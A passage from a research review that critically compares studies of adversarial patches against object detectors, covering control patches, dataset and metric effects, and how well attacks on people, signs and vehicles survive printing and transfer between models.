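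One patch for each of the 20 classes, computed on half of the images and tested on the other half, lowered the average AP from 76.85 to 56.24. In another test, with a separate patch for each image, the average fell from 76.04 to 55.42, while plain white and random noise patches in the same corner had no effect. The drop varied greatly between classes. AP fell from 79.25 to 29.66 for aeroplanes and from 75.41 to 65.20 for people, but hardly changed for dining tables.

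Pixels in one corner of an image can change the class score of an object on the other side, because each convolutional layer combines values from neighbouring positions and its outputs therefore depend on a wider area of the image than those of the layer before. In the last layers of a deep detector, this area, called the receptive field, can span the whole image. This is useful in ordinary scenes, because rails make a train more likely and a runway makes an aeroplane more likely.

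Saha and colleagues tested this explanation by shrinking the receptive field. They replaced the filters in YOLOv2's later layers with ones that cover only a single position, and the patch stopped working. AP was 59.55 without the patch and 59.57 with it. The change also lowered clean accuracy by 17 points.

They also cut objects out of some VOC photographs and pasted them into others, so that the surroundings no longer helped to predict the object. The score of a detector trained on these images fell from 65.67 to 60.35 under attack, a loss of about 5 points compared with 21 for the ordinary detector, but its clean score was 11 points lower. This is direct evidence that the data used for detection training can affect vulnerability to patches, but it does not show whether pre-training data has an effect.

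The attack also worked on street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. With the patch in the top left corner, where cars and pedestrians rarely appear, AP fell from 59.0 to 31.8 for cars and from 51.7 to 34.2 for people.

### How much of the loss comes from covering the object

A score without a control patch overstates the attack, because it includes the loss from merely covering part of the person.

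Huang and colleagues measured the effect of covering alone on INRIA, again using each detector's clean output as the truth, so the clean score is 100. A plain grey patch reduced the mAP of eight detectors to between 61.75 and 81.86, an average loss of 26 points. The patch of Thys and colleagues, a strong attack, reduced YOLOv2's mAP to 5.66, far below the 67.75 with grey. The natural-looking patch of Hu and colleagues reduced it to 38.03, a loss of 62 points, 32 of which the grey patch also caused.

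Zheng and colleagues report no control patch. If covering people lowers their detectors' accuracy about as much as it did in Huang and colleagues' test, it could account for some 40 per cent of the average 62-point drop. This is only a rough guess, because the images and patch sizes differ.

Bayer, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Higher-Order Adversarial Patches for Real-Time Object Detectors*, avoid the problem by using the score with grey patches as their baseline. They pasted patches onto about half of the people in COCO's validation images and added some at random positions. YOLOv10's AP for people, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, was 0.59 on clean images and 0.52 with grey patches, so they count only losses below 0.52 as the effect of an attack. Their scores should fall less than those of Zheng and colleagues regardless of the baseline, because about half of the people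 carry no patch.

The measured loss also depends on the colour of the control patch. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026), YOLOv5's mAP on PASCAL VOC was 48.03 with grey patches, 40.46 with white ones and 28.71 with the natural-looking patch of Hu and colleagues. That patch therefore lowers mAP by 19 points compared with grey but only 12 compared with white.

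Attack success rates also need a control, because a detection with a badly fitting box can count as a miss, as it did with AdvTexture. In *AdvSerial* (2026), a plain white patch was counted as hiding 14.29 per cent of people from YOLOv2 at the loosest overlap threshold and 98.86 per cent at the strictest.

### Why results on INRIA and COCO are not interchangeable

INRIA mostly shows pedestrians at full length, so an attacker can put the patch in the same place on every body. COCO labels any visible part of a person as a person, even a lone hand, which has no consistent place for a patch. Thys and colleagues avoided COCO for this reason.

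The same patch can reduce accuracy much more on one dataset than on another. Huang and colleagues computed a patch for YOLOv5 on INRIA's training images. With the same detector and weights, mAP fell to 1.37 on INRIA's test images but only to 37.28 on COCO images of people. The gap may exist because COCO's scenes are more varied, because the patch was optimized for INRIA, or both.

However, COCO is sometimes the easier dataset to attack. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) report white-box attacks that were more effective on COCO than on INRIA for all eight detectors, although they write that attacks were generally more effective on INRIA. Faster R-CNN, for example, kept an mAP of 28.40 on INRIA but only 8.31 on COCO. If they computed separate patches for the two datasets, this would remove the disadvantage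 that Huang and colleagues' patch had on COCO.

Zheng and colleagues combine results on INRIA and COCO images in one score. They drew their images from a pool of 2,981, of which 288 are from INRIA, so a uniform draw would include about one INRIA image in ten. Their averages are probably closer to a COCO result than to the INRIA results in most patch papers.

### Why a ranking of detectors is not a ranking of training data

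In Zheng and colleagues' table, the score under attack rises with every YOLO version, from 21.73 for YOLOv2 to 65.14 for YOLOv7. Newer detectors may be more robust, perhaps because of their training, or the attacks on them may have been weak. Thys and colleagues' original patch left YOLOv5 with an mAP of 13.39 on INRIA, and Huang and colleagues lowered this to 1.37 by improving the optimization, without changing the detector. Most patch methods were developed on older models, so some of YOLOv7's advantage may disappear once someone tunes an attack for it.

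Detector rankings also differ between papers. For the patch of Thys and colleagues on INRIA, Yan and colleagues report the same white-box scores as Huang and colleagues for YOLOv2, YOLOv3, YOLOv4 and YOLOv5. But for Faster R-CNN, Huang and colleagues report 8.62, which makes it one of the easier detectors to fool, while Yan and colleagues report 39.41, which makes it the hardest.

Researchers could learn little about the effect of training data even from a stable ranking. The eleven detectors differ in architecture, training recipe and year, and any of these could explain why one keeps more of its accuracy than another. If all eleven were trained for detection on COCO, as is usual, the detection dataset did not vary. To measure the effect of the detection dataset or of pre-training, researchers would have to train the same architecture in the same way, changing only the data or the starting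 weights, and compute a new patch for each detector.

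## How much of the effect survives in front of a camera?

In most benchmark tests, researchers paste the patch into an image file, so the detector receives nearly the same pixels that the attacker computed. The printer, the lighting and the camera all alter a printed patch before it reaches the detector. Printed patches usually work less well than pasted ones, but they can lose anywhere from almost none to almost all of their effect, depending on the viewing conditions and how the attacker prepared the patch.

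### What printing and photographing change

Printing changes the colours that the printer can't reproduce, and the light in the scene then changes the whole pattern. Under a blue lamp, the red parts reflect little light and look almost black, so the contrast between red and dark areas disappears. Very bright light causes clipping, where a camera with a fixed exposure records everything above a certain brightness as plain white, erasing the pattern in those areas.

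A patch fills fewer pixels when it is farther from the camera or turned at an angle to it. A patch 60 pixels wide at 3 metres is 20 pixels wide at 9 metres and has a ninth of the area. If it turns 60° away from the camera, it looks half as wide. Blur from the lens or movement mixes neighbouring colours, which removes the finest details first. Folds, other objects or the wearer's body can hide part of the pattern.

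Expectation over transformation can prepare a patch for scaling and rotation, but the effect of real light on paper is harder to simulate.

### The same patches pasted and photographed

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) measured the overall loss. The team computed 60 patches for appearing attacks and printed them about 25 centimetres wide. Each patch was meant to make one of three COCO-trained detectors report one of ten objects, such as an apple or a person. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 phone photographs of the patches in public places, indoors and outdoors. The team also pasted the same patches into COCO images. An attack counted as successful if the detector reported an object at the patch with confidence above 0.3.

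These are the success rates, in per cent, when the detector was the one for which the patch was computed:

| Detector | Target class, pasted | Target class, photographed | Any class, pasted | Any class, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50 | 17 | 89 | 43 |
| SSD | 23 | 6 | 70 | 20 |
| RetinaNet | 39 | 3 | 78 | 29 |

Only about a third of the targeted successes survived for Faster R-CNN when the patches were photographed, and fewer than a tenth for RetinaNet. Patch size may explain part of the drop. Larger patches worked better in Braunegg and colleagues' tests, and they pasted in patches that covered 5 to 25 per cent of the image, while a photographed patch typically fills about 2 per cent.

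The columns for any class are weaker evidence of an attack, because detectors often labelled the square patches "kite" and the round ones "doughnut", and they might do the same with a plain square or circle.

The volunteers chose their own distances, angles and lighting, so the photographs are realistic, but it is hard to tell which of these factors weakened the patches.

### Distance, angle and light

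Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, printed two patches on ordinary paper and filmed them with a webcam in a fixed indoor scene with a few household objects and a picture of a person. They changed one physical factor at a time, then tried to reproduce each change digitally. One patch, made with Lee and Kolter's method, attacks YOLOv3 from anywhere in the scene. The other has to overlap an object to hide it from YOLOv5.

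Changes in geometry had similar effects in the digital and physical tests, although the digital patch was stronger overall. The YOLOv3 patch still worked when tilted by up to about 40° but lost its effect when rotated by more than 20° in the plane of the image, even though it had been optimized with rotations.

The YOLOv5 patch was also sensitive to tilting. These are the detector's average confidences for four of the objects:

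| Object | No patch | Patch facing the camera | Patch tilted 60° one way | Patch tilted 60° the other way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person (picture) | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Cup | 0.78 | 0 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Bottle | 0.67 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Tennis racket | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

With the patch facing the camera, the detector missed the cup and the bottle completely. At a tilt of 60°, it found most of the objects again with nearly normal confidence. Some of this difference is unrelated to the patch's pattern, because any piece of paper covers less of a cup when tilted.

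Changes in light were much harder to reproduce digitally. When the room became so bright that the image clipped, the YOLOv3 patch no longer lowered mAP. Brightening the image digitally had no such effect, and dimming the room made little difference.

With a coloured lamp, mAP was 0.40 in the real scene but only 0.14 in the digital imitation, so the attack was much weaker than the digital test indicated. The printed patch failed under blue and purple light, which Schack and colleagues suggest may be related to the colours of COCO's images. However, some of the gap between the two scores could come from a poor imitation of the lamp, because they chose the digital colour settings with a small neural network trained on only 23 images.

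Zheng and colleagues tested more patches on people, printing 30 and taking 540 frames with an iPhone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, at angles from −90° to 90° and at five light levels. AP rose from about 60 to 85 per cent as the distance increased, so the patches became much weaker. They were also weaker in brighter light, which agrees with the indoor tests. With defences running, AP was 30 to 50 per cent lower within 30° of a head-on view than at other angles, so the patches worked best when they faced the camera.

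These trends are plausible, but 540 frames amount to only 18 per patch, too few to try every combination of distance, angle and light. The test was also designed to compare defences, which may have raised the AP figures. The camera may therefore not explain the whole difference between the 60 to 85 per cent and the average of 30.74 for undefended detectors and pasted patches.

### Cars seen from above

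Patches can keep nearly all their strength after printing if the attacker computes them for a specific place. In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) attacked a YOLOv3 detector that they had pre-trained on COCO and fine-tuned on 20,306 overhead images of cars. They had full access to the fine-tuned weights and computed the patches on photographs of the two places where they later tested the patches.

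One type of patch was a sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof. The other was a set of three strips on the ground around the car, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide. The team filmed three cars from a tenth-floor balcony 40 metres above a side street and from a drone 60 metres above a car park.

The table gives the share of the detector's original objectness score for the car that remained with each patch in place, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack. The shares for pasted and printed patches are averaged slightly differently, so they are only roughly comparable.

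| Place and position | Random pattern, pasted | Computed patch, pasted | Computed patch, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side street, on the roof | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0.20 to 0.34 |
| Side street, around the car | 0.78 | 0.19 | 0.43 and 0.75 |
| Car park, on the roof | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 |

On the side street, the printed roof patches worked about as well as the digital ones. This held for two cars, in sun and shade, whether the cars were moving or parked. The strips on the ground were more effective than the roof patches digitally but less effective in physical tests.

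In the car park, the patch left 0.21 of the score for a blue car in the shade, 0.51 for a grey car in the sun and 0.75 for a white car in the sun. Each condition had only one car, so it's impossible to separate the effect of the light from that of the car. The last two figures are no lower than the 0.49 for a random pattern pasted onto the roof. Du and colleagues did not film a printed random pattern, so there is no good evidence that the computed pattern did anything more than cover the roof on those two cars.

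Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, ran new digital tests with the same design but took their physical results from Du and colleagues. A roof patch cut the detector's mAP from 56.22 to 5.98, and a random pattern in the same position cut it to 20.01. For the strips, mAP was 7.46 with the adversarial pattern and 27.28 with a random one. Woo and Lee suggest that roof patches keep more of their effect in the physical world because they move with the car and stay in view, whereas strips on the ground are easily misaligned or partly hidden.

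Both studies also simulated rain, fog, snow and changes in sunlight during the optimization, and both concluded from objectness scores that this did not help. But in Woo and Lee's results, patches optimized with simulated weather lowered mAP more in all six comparisons. For the roof patch on ordinary images, mAP was 4.10 with simulated weather and 5.98 without. Neither study filmed printed patches made with simulated weather.

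These experiments show that a detector can remain vulnerable after fine-tuning on a very different kind of image. They used only one set of starting weights, so they don't show whether pre-training on COCO made the detector easier or harder to fool.

### Road signs in realistic light

Photographing thousands of printed patches is slow and expensive. As a compromise, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues drew digital patches onto real street photographs as realistically as possible in *REAP* (2023). Their benchmark contains 14,651 road signs. For each one, they worked out how to distort the patch to fit the sign's position and how to adjust its brightness and contrast to match the light. They chose the rendering method by comparing its results with 44 photographs of real signs that carried printed patches.

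The attacks targeted three detectors trained on road signs: Faster R-CNN, the one-stage detector YOLOF, and DINO, a relative of DETR. The attacker had the detector's weights and computed one patch for each type of sign. The table gives the percentage of signs that each detector missed or misclassified, with and without adversarial training, which adds freshly attacked images to the training data.

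| Patch size | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO | Faster R-CNN, adv. trained | YOLOF, adv. trained | DINO, adv. trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 4.3 | 18.5 | 14.1 | 3.1 | 21.0 | 9.4 |
| 10 × 10 inches | 15.4 | 33.7 | 32.0 | 3.8 | 22.5 | 1.8 |
| 10 × 20 inches | 22.4 | 42.7 | 35.4 | 6.1 | 27.1 | 1.2 |
| Two of 10 × 20 inches | 50.0 | 72.8 | 62.8 | 13.9 | 57.7 | 3.6 |

Hingun and colleagues' conclusions that patches fail on most images and that adversarial training almost completely stops them hold for the smallest patch but not for the largest. The smallest patch raised the error rate of the ordinary detectors by 11 to 18 percentage points and that of the adversarially trained ones by less than 2. In a simpler version of the benchmark with 11 types of sign, the largest patches succeeded on 82 to 86 per cent of the signs that the ordinary detectors had found. After adversarial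 training, they still succeeded on 54 per cent for Faster R-CNN and 64 per cent for YOLOF, but only 4 per cent for DINO.

Another oddity is that, after adversarial training, DINO missed fewer signs with patches than without. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the patches. It may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, in which case its low error rate would be a poor measure of its robustness.

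Patch size is thus one reason these results look milder than those for people. On a 36-inch stop sign, the smallest patch covers about 9 per cent of the surface and the largest about 37 per cent. Hingun and colleagues point out that earlier attacks on stop signs reported high success rates but used patches close to this largest size. With the largest patch, Faster R-CNN's mAP fell from 72.9 to 18.2, a loss of 75 per cent. In Zheng and colleagues' digital test on people, Faster R-CNN lost 52 per cent of its AP50. The two scores are not equivalent, but they do not suggest that signs are safer than people when the patch is large. Covering more than a third of a sign would probably cause some errors whatever the patch showed.

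Another reason is that the attackers had little data. They computed each patch from five images, or 50 in the simpler version, while Wu and colleagues used 10,000 for their patches against person detectors. More images might have produced stronger patches.

Realistic rendering also made a large difference. On computer-drawn signs pasted into photographs, the smallest patch succeeded in 57 to 89 per cent of cases, compared with 28 to 39 per cent on the real signs. Lighting mattered more than perspective. When Hingun and colleagues left out the adjustment for light, the attack's success rate rose by 23 percentage points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Most tests of person detection use pasted patches without adjusting for light, so they probably overstate the threat.

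### Simulated streets and reconstructed scenes

Later studies mostly agree that patches are much weaker under varied viewing conditions. For *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) used the driving simulator CARLA, where they could show every attack under exactly the same conditions. They rendered 7,200 images per attack, across ten kinds of weather, five distances, eight directions around the object and two camera heights. They compared 48 detectors, with unmodified objects and random noise as controls.

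Most attacks on person detection reduced recall by less than 20 per cent. AdvTexture, a clothing pattern, was the most effective of these. Attacks on vehicle detection reduced recall more, and one called ACTIVE did so by more than 70 per cent for some detectors. Lian and colleagues attribute the difference to the design of the attacks. The stronger vehicle attacks optimize a pattern for the whole three-dimensional surface, while most attacks on people use a flat patch that works only from certain directions.

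The low success rates come partly from the camera conditions and partly from the change of detector. Lian and colleagues tested existing patterns on many newer detectors, but most of the patterns had been computed for older ones. An attacker who computed a new patch for each detector would probably succeed more often.

Simulated streets also don't look exactly like real ones. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, instead built three-dimensional models of real places from ordinary photographs, attached a patch to an object in the model and rendered the scene from new viewpoints. To check the method, they printed the same patches, stuck them on seven real objects, such as a stop sign and a laptop, and took photographs from matching positions. They also tried the usual shortcut of distorting a flat patch and pasting it into the image. This check used an image classifier, not a detector. The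 table shows some of the success rates, in per cent:

| Distance | Viewing angle | Printed patch | Flat patch pasted in | Patch in the 3D model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 to 3 m | 45° or more | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
| All | All | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

In close views from the side, the pasted patch appeared to succeed 60 per cent of the time, while the printed one almost never did. The 3D model correctly predicted this failure, but it greatly overestimated the attack's success at 3 metres or more. Its overall average is so accurate partly because its overestimates and underestimates cancel out. The printed patches did work well from the side at 1 to 3 metres, so a steep angle doesn't always defeat a patch. With only seven objects, this may depend on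 which ones happened to be in each group.

Yuan and Zhang then tested hiding attacks on YOLOv8 and RT-DETR in 59 scenes with everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with road signs, rendering 2,457 views of each scene. They subtracted the detector's failures without a patch from its failures with one. The patches worked best near the view they were computed for and weakened as the camera moved away, particularly in the driving scenes. The two detectors were vulnerable from different camera positions, even when the patch worked on both from the original view.

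These findings support Hingun and colleagues' view that simple digital tests overstate the danger. Neither later study tested the stronger claim that adversarial training is a sufficient defence. Yuan and Zhang did not vary the lighting, so they could not check whether it matters more than geometry.

One set of tests used targeted attacks on classifiers to compare precautions an attacker might take. Patches computed without expectation over transformation almost never worked from new viewpoints. Simulating changes in perspective, size and position helped a great deal, but simulating only blur and noise did not. The penalty for unprintable colours made little difference, but the patches were rendered on a computer and never printed, so this test can't show whether the penalty is useful.

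## Does a patch made on one model work on a model with other weights or training data?

In most of the camera tests, the attacker had optimized the patch for the same detector that was tested. A black-box attacker has to rely on the patch transferring to a target that may have retrained weights, a different architecture, a different training dataset, or different kinds of input images from those used to optimize the patch. Patches often remain partly effective despite these differences. Researchers have tested transfer to new architectures and new images many times, but they have rarely changed only the target's training data.

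### The same architecture with retrained weights

Wu and colleagues ran an early systematic test. They computed patches on COCO images for YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. The C4 version looks for objects in features of a single resolution, and the FPN version in features of several resolutions. For each detector, they downloaded public weights trained on COCO and also trained their own. The table shows the AP for people when the patch came from the downloaded weights:

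| Detector | Weights tested | No patch | Grey patch | Computed patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (C4) | downloaded | 78.7 | 45.9 | 24.5 |
| Faster R-CNN (C4) | retrained | 78.7 | 49.6 | 24.5 |
| Faster R-CNN (FPN) | downloaded | 82.2 | 50.0 | 23.5 |
| Faster R-CNN (FPN) | retrained | 82.1 | 50.8 | 19.6 |
| YOLOv2 | downloaded | 63.6 | 48.0 | 10.7 |
| YOLOv2 | retrained | 62.7 | 47.1 | 7.5 |
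| YOLOv3 | downloaded | 81.6 | 65.6 | 17.8 |
| YOLOv3 | retrained | 74.5 | 57.5 | 36.1 |

For three of the four detectors, the patch worked at least as well on the retrained weights as on the downloaded weights it was computed for. The exception was YOLOv3, where the patch lowered AP by 48 points more than grey did on the downloaded weights, but by only 21 points more on the retrained ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that all the patches transferred well, which seems too generous for YOLOv3. Their retrained YOLOv3 was also 7 points less accurate on clean images, so its training probably differed from the original in more than the random seed.

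They describe these models as "retrained from scratch" but don't specify the starting weights. They may have started from random weights, or they may have repeated only the detection training, starting as usual with a backbone pre-trained on ImageNet. In the second case, the downloaded and retrained detectors may have had the same starting weights, which could partly explain why the patches transferred. The experiment is good evidence that a patch can still work after a new round of detection training, but not that it can still work on a model with different starting weights.

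Perturbations of the whole image can transfer less well than patches. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) tested an early attack of this type called TOG (targeted objectness gradient). TOG cut mAP from 78.72 to 1.88 on the YOLOv3 model it was computed for, but only from 75.84 to 59.47 on another implementation of YOLOv3. A patch may transfer better because it has to work on thousands of images, whereas TOG computes a new perturbation for each image.

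### A different architecture

Wu and colleagues also tested every patch on the other architectures. These are the AP scores for people with the downloaded weights:

| Patch computed on | Faster R-CNN (C4) | Faster R-CNN (FPN) | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN (C4) | 24.5 | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Faster R-CNN (FPN) | 20.9 | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
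| YOLOv3 | 28.3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |
| YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN (FPN) together | 20.0 | 23.2 | 17.5 | 39.0 |
| None (grey patch) | 45.9 | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |

Some patches transferred much better than others. The YOLOv2 patch worked well on all the detectors, while the patch from the C4 version of Faster R-CNN lowered YOLOv3's score only 8 points more than a plain grey patch did. The YOLOv2 patch did slightly more damage to both versions of Faster R-CNN than their own patches did. The Faster R-CNN patches were therefore not the strongest possible, so a white-box test can understate how vulnerable a detector is.

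Making the patch on a model with the same architecture gave the attacker almost no advantage against the retrained YOLOv3. The patch from the downloaded YOLOv3 left the retrained model's score at 36.1, compared with 36.9 for a patch from the retrained FPN version of Faster R-CNN and 25.7 for the YOLOv2 patch.

An attacker who doesn't know the target detector can compute one patch against several detectors at once by adding up their losses. In this test, such ensembles brought little benefit. The patch computed on YOLOv2 and Faster R-CNN together was about as good as the YOLOv2-only patch against Faster R-CNN and much worse against YOLOv3. Adding YOLOv3 itself to an ensemble lowered YOLOv3's AP to 29.8, but the YOLOv2-only patch lowered it to 18.1. On images from INRIA and PASCAL VOC, however, Wu and colleagues found the ensemble patches most effective.

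They also tested whether any busy pattern would work. YOLOv2 scored 43.4 with a crop from a Georges Seurat painting that resembles the YOLOv2 patch, not far below its 48.0 with grey. In a test with 630 photographs of people holding printed posters, the YOLOv2 patch also worked poorly upside down. The detectors were evidently reacting to something more specific than the pattern's general style.

The posters transferred unevenly between detectors. FCOS, an anchor-free detector that Wu and colleagues had not used to compute any patch, was the most vulnerable. The FPN version of Faster R-CNN was barely affected, although the same patches had more than halved its AP in digital tests. On sweatshirts, the patterns computed for YOLOv2 hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but transferred poorly to other detectors. FCOS resisted the sweatshirts, even though the posters had fooled it easily.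 A patch that transfers between models in digital tests may therefore not transfer when it is printed on clothing.

Bayer, Münch and colleagues (2024) ran a larger comparison in *Network Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-Time Object Detection*, using 28 newer detectors from six families: YOLOv7 to YOLOv10, YOLO-NAS and RT-DETR. They computed ten patches for each detector on INRIA's training images and tested all 280 patches on every detector. Patches made on larger models usually transferred better than patches made on smaller models of the same family. The best came from the larger YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 models, which were also among the hardest to fool.

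Patches from YOLO-NAS, RT-DETR and the two smallest YOLOv8 models transferred poorly. Patches from most other models lowered YOLO-NAS's performance more than its own patches did. As with Faster R-CNN in the earlier study, the optimization may have worked badly on these models. Bayer and colleagues present their results as colour charts without individual scores, so the patterns are easier to see than the size of the differences.

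The study used the official COCO weights for all 28 detectors, so the models had all been trained on the same images. This may have helped the patches transfer. The study tested transfer between architectures but not between detection datasets.

Bayer and colleagues also found that all the detectors were sensitive to a patch of exactly medium grey. They suspect that this comes from training, where developers often use this shade to pad images or fill gaps between them. If they are right, a grey control patch is not entirely neutral, and comparing an attack with it may slightly understate the attack's effect.

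Two papers from 2026 propose attacks designed to transfer. Yan and colleagues computed a patch for each of eight detectors and tested each patch on all eight. Each detector's clean output again counts as 100. On INRIA, mAP averaged 10.4 when a patch was tested on the detector it was computed for and 16.4 when it was tested on the others. On COCO, the averages were 3.8 and 10.5.

These results are very strong, and covering people can't explain most of the drop, since plain grey patches left mAP above 60 in Huang and colleagues' INRIA test. The table's labels and the text give different axes for the target detector, which doesn't affect the averages but makes individual detectors harder to compare. Depending on which is right, either YOLOv2 is extremely easy to fool with any patch, or patches computed on YOLOv2 fool almost every detector.

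*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* introduces AdvAD, an attack that optimizes one patch against an ensemble of YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN on INRIA images, adjusting the weight of each detector's loss during optimization. SSD was the only detector in the test that the attack had not used. On COCO, SSD's mAP was 56.89 with a grey patch, 37.47 with Thys and colleagues' patch computed on YOLOv5 alone, and 32.08 with AdvAD. On PASCAL VOC, the corresponding scores were 49.30, 28.84 and 26.31.

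The ensemble therefore gained 3 to 5 points over a much older method, though some of this gain may come from AdvAD's other changes to the optimization. The ensemble's benefit looks even less certain in the test on Faster R-CNN. A patch computed on YOLOv5 and SSD left this unseen detector with an mAP of 33.87 on COCO, while the older patch, computed on YOLOv5 alone, left it slightly lower, at 33.57.

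### Other images, and what counts as success

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, took patches computed on INRIA and tested them on COCO and seven sets of driving images, including KITTI and nuScenes. INRIA's images are around 600 pixels wide and show people at a fairly large size. The driving images are 1,200 to 1,900 pixels wide, and most pedestrians in them are small.

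Some well-known patches lost nearly all their effect. With the patch of Thys and colleagues, YOLOv2's mAP averaged 76.33 over the eight other datasets, compared with 81.74 with a random pattern. In Huang and colleagues' test, the same patch had reduced YOLOv2's mAP to 5.66 on INRIA. Differences in the set-up may explain some of the gap, but a patch can clearly depend heavily on the kind of image it was optimized for.

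Cao and colleagues also argue that mAP overstates how well patches hide people because it counts badly fitting boxes as misses, as with AdvTexture. A patch often makes a detector split one person into several small boxes or draw a box around only the head, but a car would probably still brake in either case. They therefore propose a stricter measure, the practical attack success rate (PASR), which counts a person as hidden only if no predicted box touches the true box. An image counts as a success if at least one person in it is hidden.

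The two measures can disagree completely. These are the results on Faster R-CNN for patches computed on YOLOv2 (or for no detector, in the case of the random pattern), averaged over the eight datasets:

| Patch | mAP (lower means a stronger attack) | PASR (higher means a stronger attack) |
|---|---|---|
| Random pattern | 82.50 | 23.07 |
| Thys and colleagues | 74.70 | 31.56 |
| Huang and colleagues | 53.39 | 26.03 |
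| Cao and colleagues | 27.00 | 47.46 |

Huang and colleagues' patch lowered mAP by 29 points compared with the random pattern but completely hid somebody in only 3 per cent more of the images. The older patch by Thys and colleagues lowered mAP less but hid people more often. These results are a good reason to be careful with the very low mAP scores that Yan and colleagues report. Part of their loss function is designed to push boxes away from their true position, which can lower mAP without hiding anyone.

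PASR also has a weakness. Its test for each person is strict, but an image counts as a success if even one person is hidden. If a patch hides each pedestrian independently with a probability of 10 per cent, an image with one pedestrian counts as a success 10 per cent of the time, but an image with five does so 41 per cent of the time. The random pattern's PASR of 23 per cent shows how high the measure can be without any attack.

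The choice of metric can change conclusions about transfer between datasets. With Cao and colleagues' YOLOv2 patch, the average mAP of the other detectors was 21.02 on INRIA and 30.87 on nuImages, a driving dataset, so the attack seems weaker on nuImages. But PASR was 27.54 per cent on INRIA and 55.83 per cent on nuImages, about twice as high. This may be because small pedestrians are easier to miss altogether, and an image may contain several of them. Cao and colleagues don't give a score for the random pattern on each dataset, so it's unclear how much of the difference is due to the patch.

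Their own attack was adapted to driving images in two ways. The loss multiplies the detector's confidence by the IoU with the true box, so the patch is optimized mainly to suppress well-placed boxes. They also added wide borders to half of the training images, which makes the people smaller relative to the picture. For patches computed on YOLOv2, the average PASR on driving images was 47.71 per cent, compared with 35.94 per cent for Huang and colleagues' attack. In a road test at about 7 kilometres per hour, YOLOv4-tiny missed a pedestrian with the printed patch for 2.3 consecutive seconds, compared with at most 0.4 seconds for three older patches.

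Controls matter just as much when a patch is meant to work on other kinds of object. Wu and colleagues computed patches to hide people, horses and buses, and tested each on all 20 classes of PASCAL VOC. Class scores averaged 75.4 without a patch, 15.9 with the horse patch and 14.5 with the bus patch. A plain grey patch gave an average of 18.0, so most of the drop with the horse and bus patches came from covering the objects. Only the person patch did much better than the grey one, with an average of 5.3, and it hid horses and buses better than the patches made for them.

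### Detectors trained on other datasets

The tests on new images used the same detectors throughout. Wu and colleagues also took patches computed with COCO images and COCO-trained models, pasted them onto people in INRIA images, and tested them on detectors trained on COCO and detectors trained on PASCAL VOC. The patches worked on both sets, but the COCO-trained detectors were more robust.

The patches should have had an advantage against the COCO-trained models, because Wu and colleagues had computed them on models of that kind, while the VOC-trained detectors had different weights and training images. But the result doesn't show that COCO's content makes a detector robust. COCO has about seven times as many training images as VOC, and a detector that has seen fewer people may also be worse at detecting people who hold any object in front of themselves. Wu and colleagues varied the data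 for the whole detection training, so the comparison also doesn't show which pre-training would be best for a backbone.

If patches exploit something that detectors learn from their data, they should transfer better between models that share training images. Bayer and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Staff and colleagues that supports this. In that study, the whole-image attack TOG transferred better between detectors whose training sets overlapped more.

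Manasut, Ibtasham and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Transferability of TOG Adversarial Attacks in YOLO Models*, examined the same question with ships. They fine-tuned six YOLO models on each of three maritime datasets and on every combination of them, which gave 42 detectors. They then used each detector to attack all 42, a total of 1,764 attacks. They used a version of TOG that makes a detector report ships that aren't there by changing each pixel value by at most 8 out of 255, so these were not patch attacks either.

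The table shows the average drop in the target's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5, as a percentage of its original score, for attacks computed on models trained on a single dataset:

| Attacking model trained on | All targets | Only targets with no maritime training data in common |
|---|---|---|
| ABOships-PLUS | 13.45 | 2.23 |
| SeaShips | 5.70 | 6.39 |
| SMD-Plus | 9.07 | 7.37 |

When the models shared no maritime data, patches made on ABOships-PLUS detectors had almost no effect, but those made on SeaShips detectors worked slightly better. This is probably because the two columns contain different targets. Detectors trained on ABOships-PLUS, which has many small ships that blend into the background, lost the most accuracy under attack. Excluding targets that share data with the attacker removes all of these detectors if the attacker was trained on ABOships-PLUS, but leaves many of them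 if it was trained on SeaShips. The results therefore can't separate the effect of shared data from that of an easy target.

Attacks from models trained on all three datasets caused an average drop of 11.20 per cent, compared with 9.41 per cent for attacks from models trained on one. Manasut and colleagues found no significant advantage for larger training sets once they excluded pairs of models that shared training data. This fits the idea that overlap matters more than quantity, although without overlap they could only compare models trained on one dataset with those trained on two.

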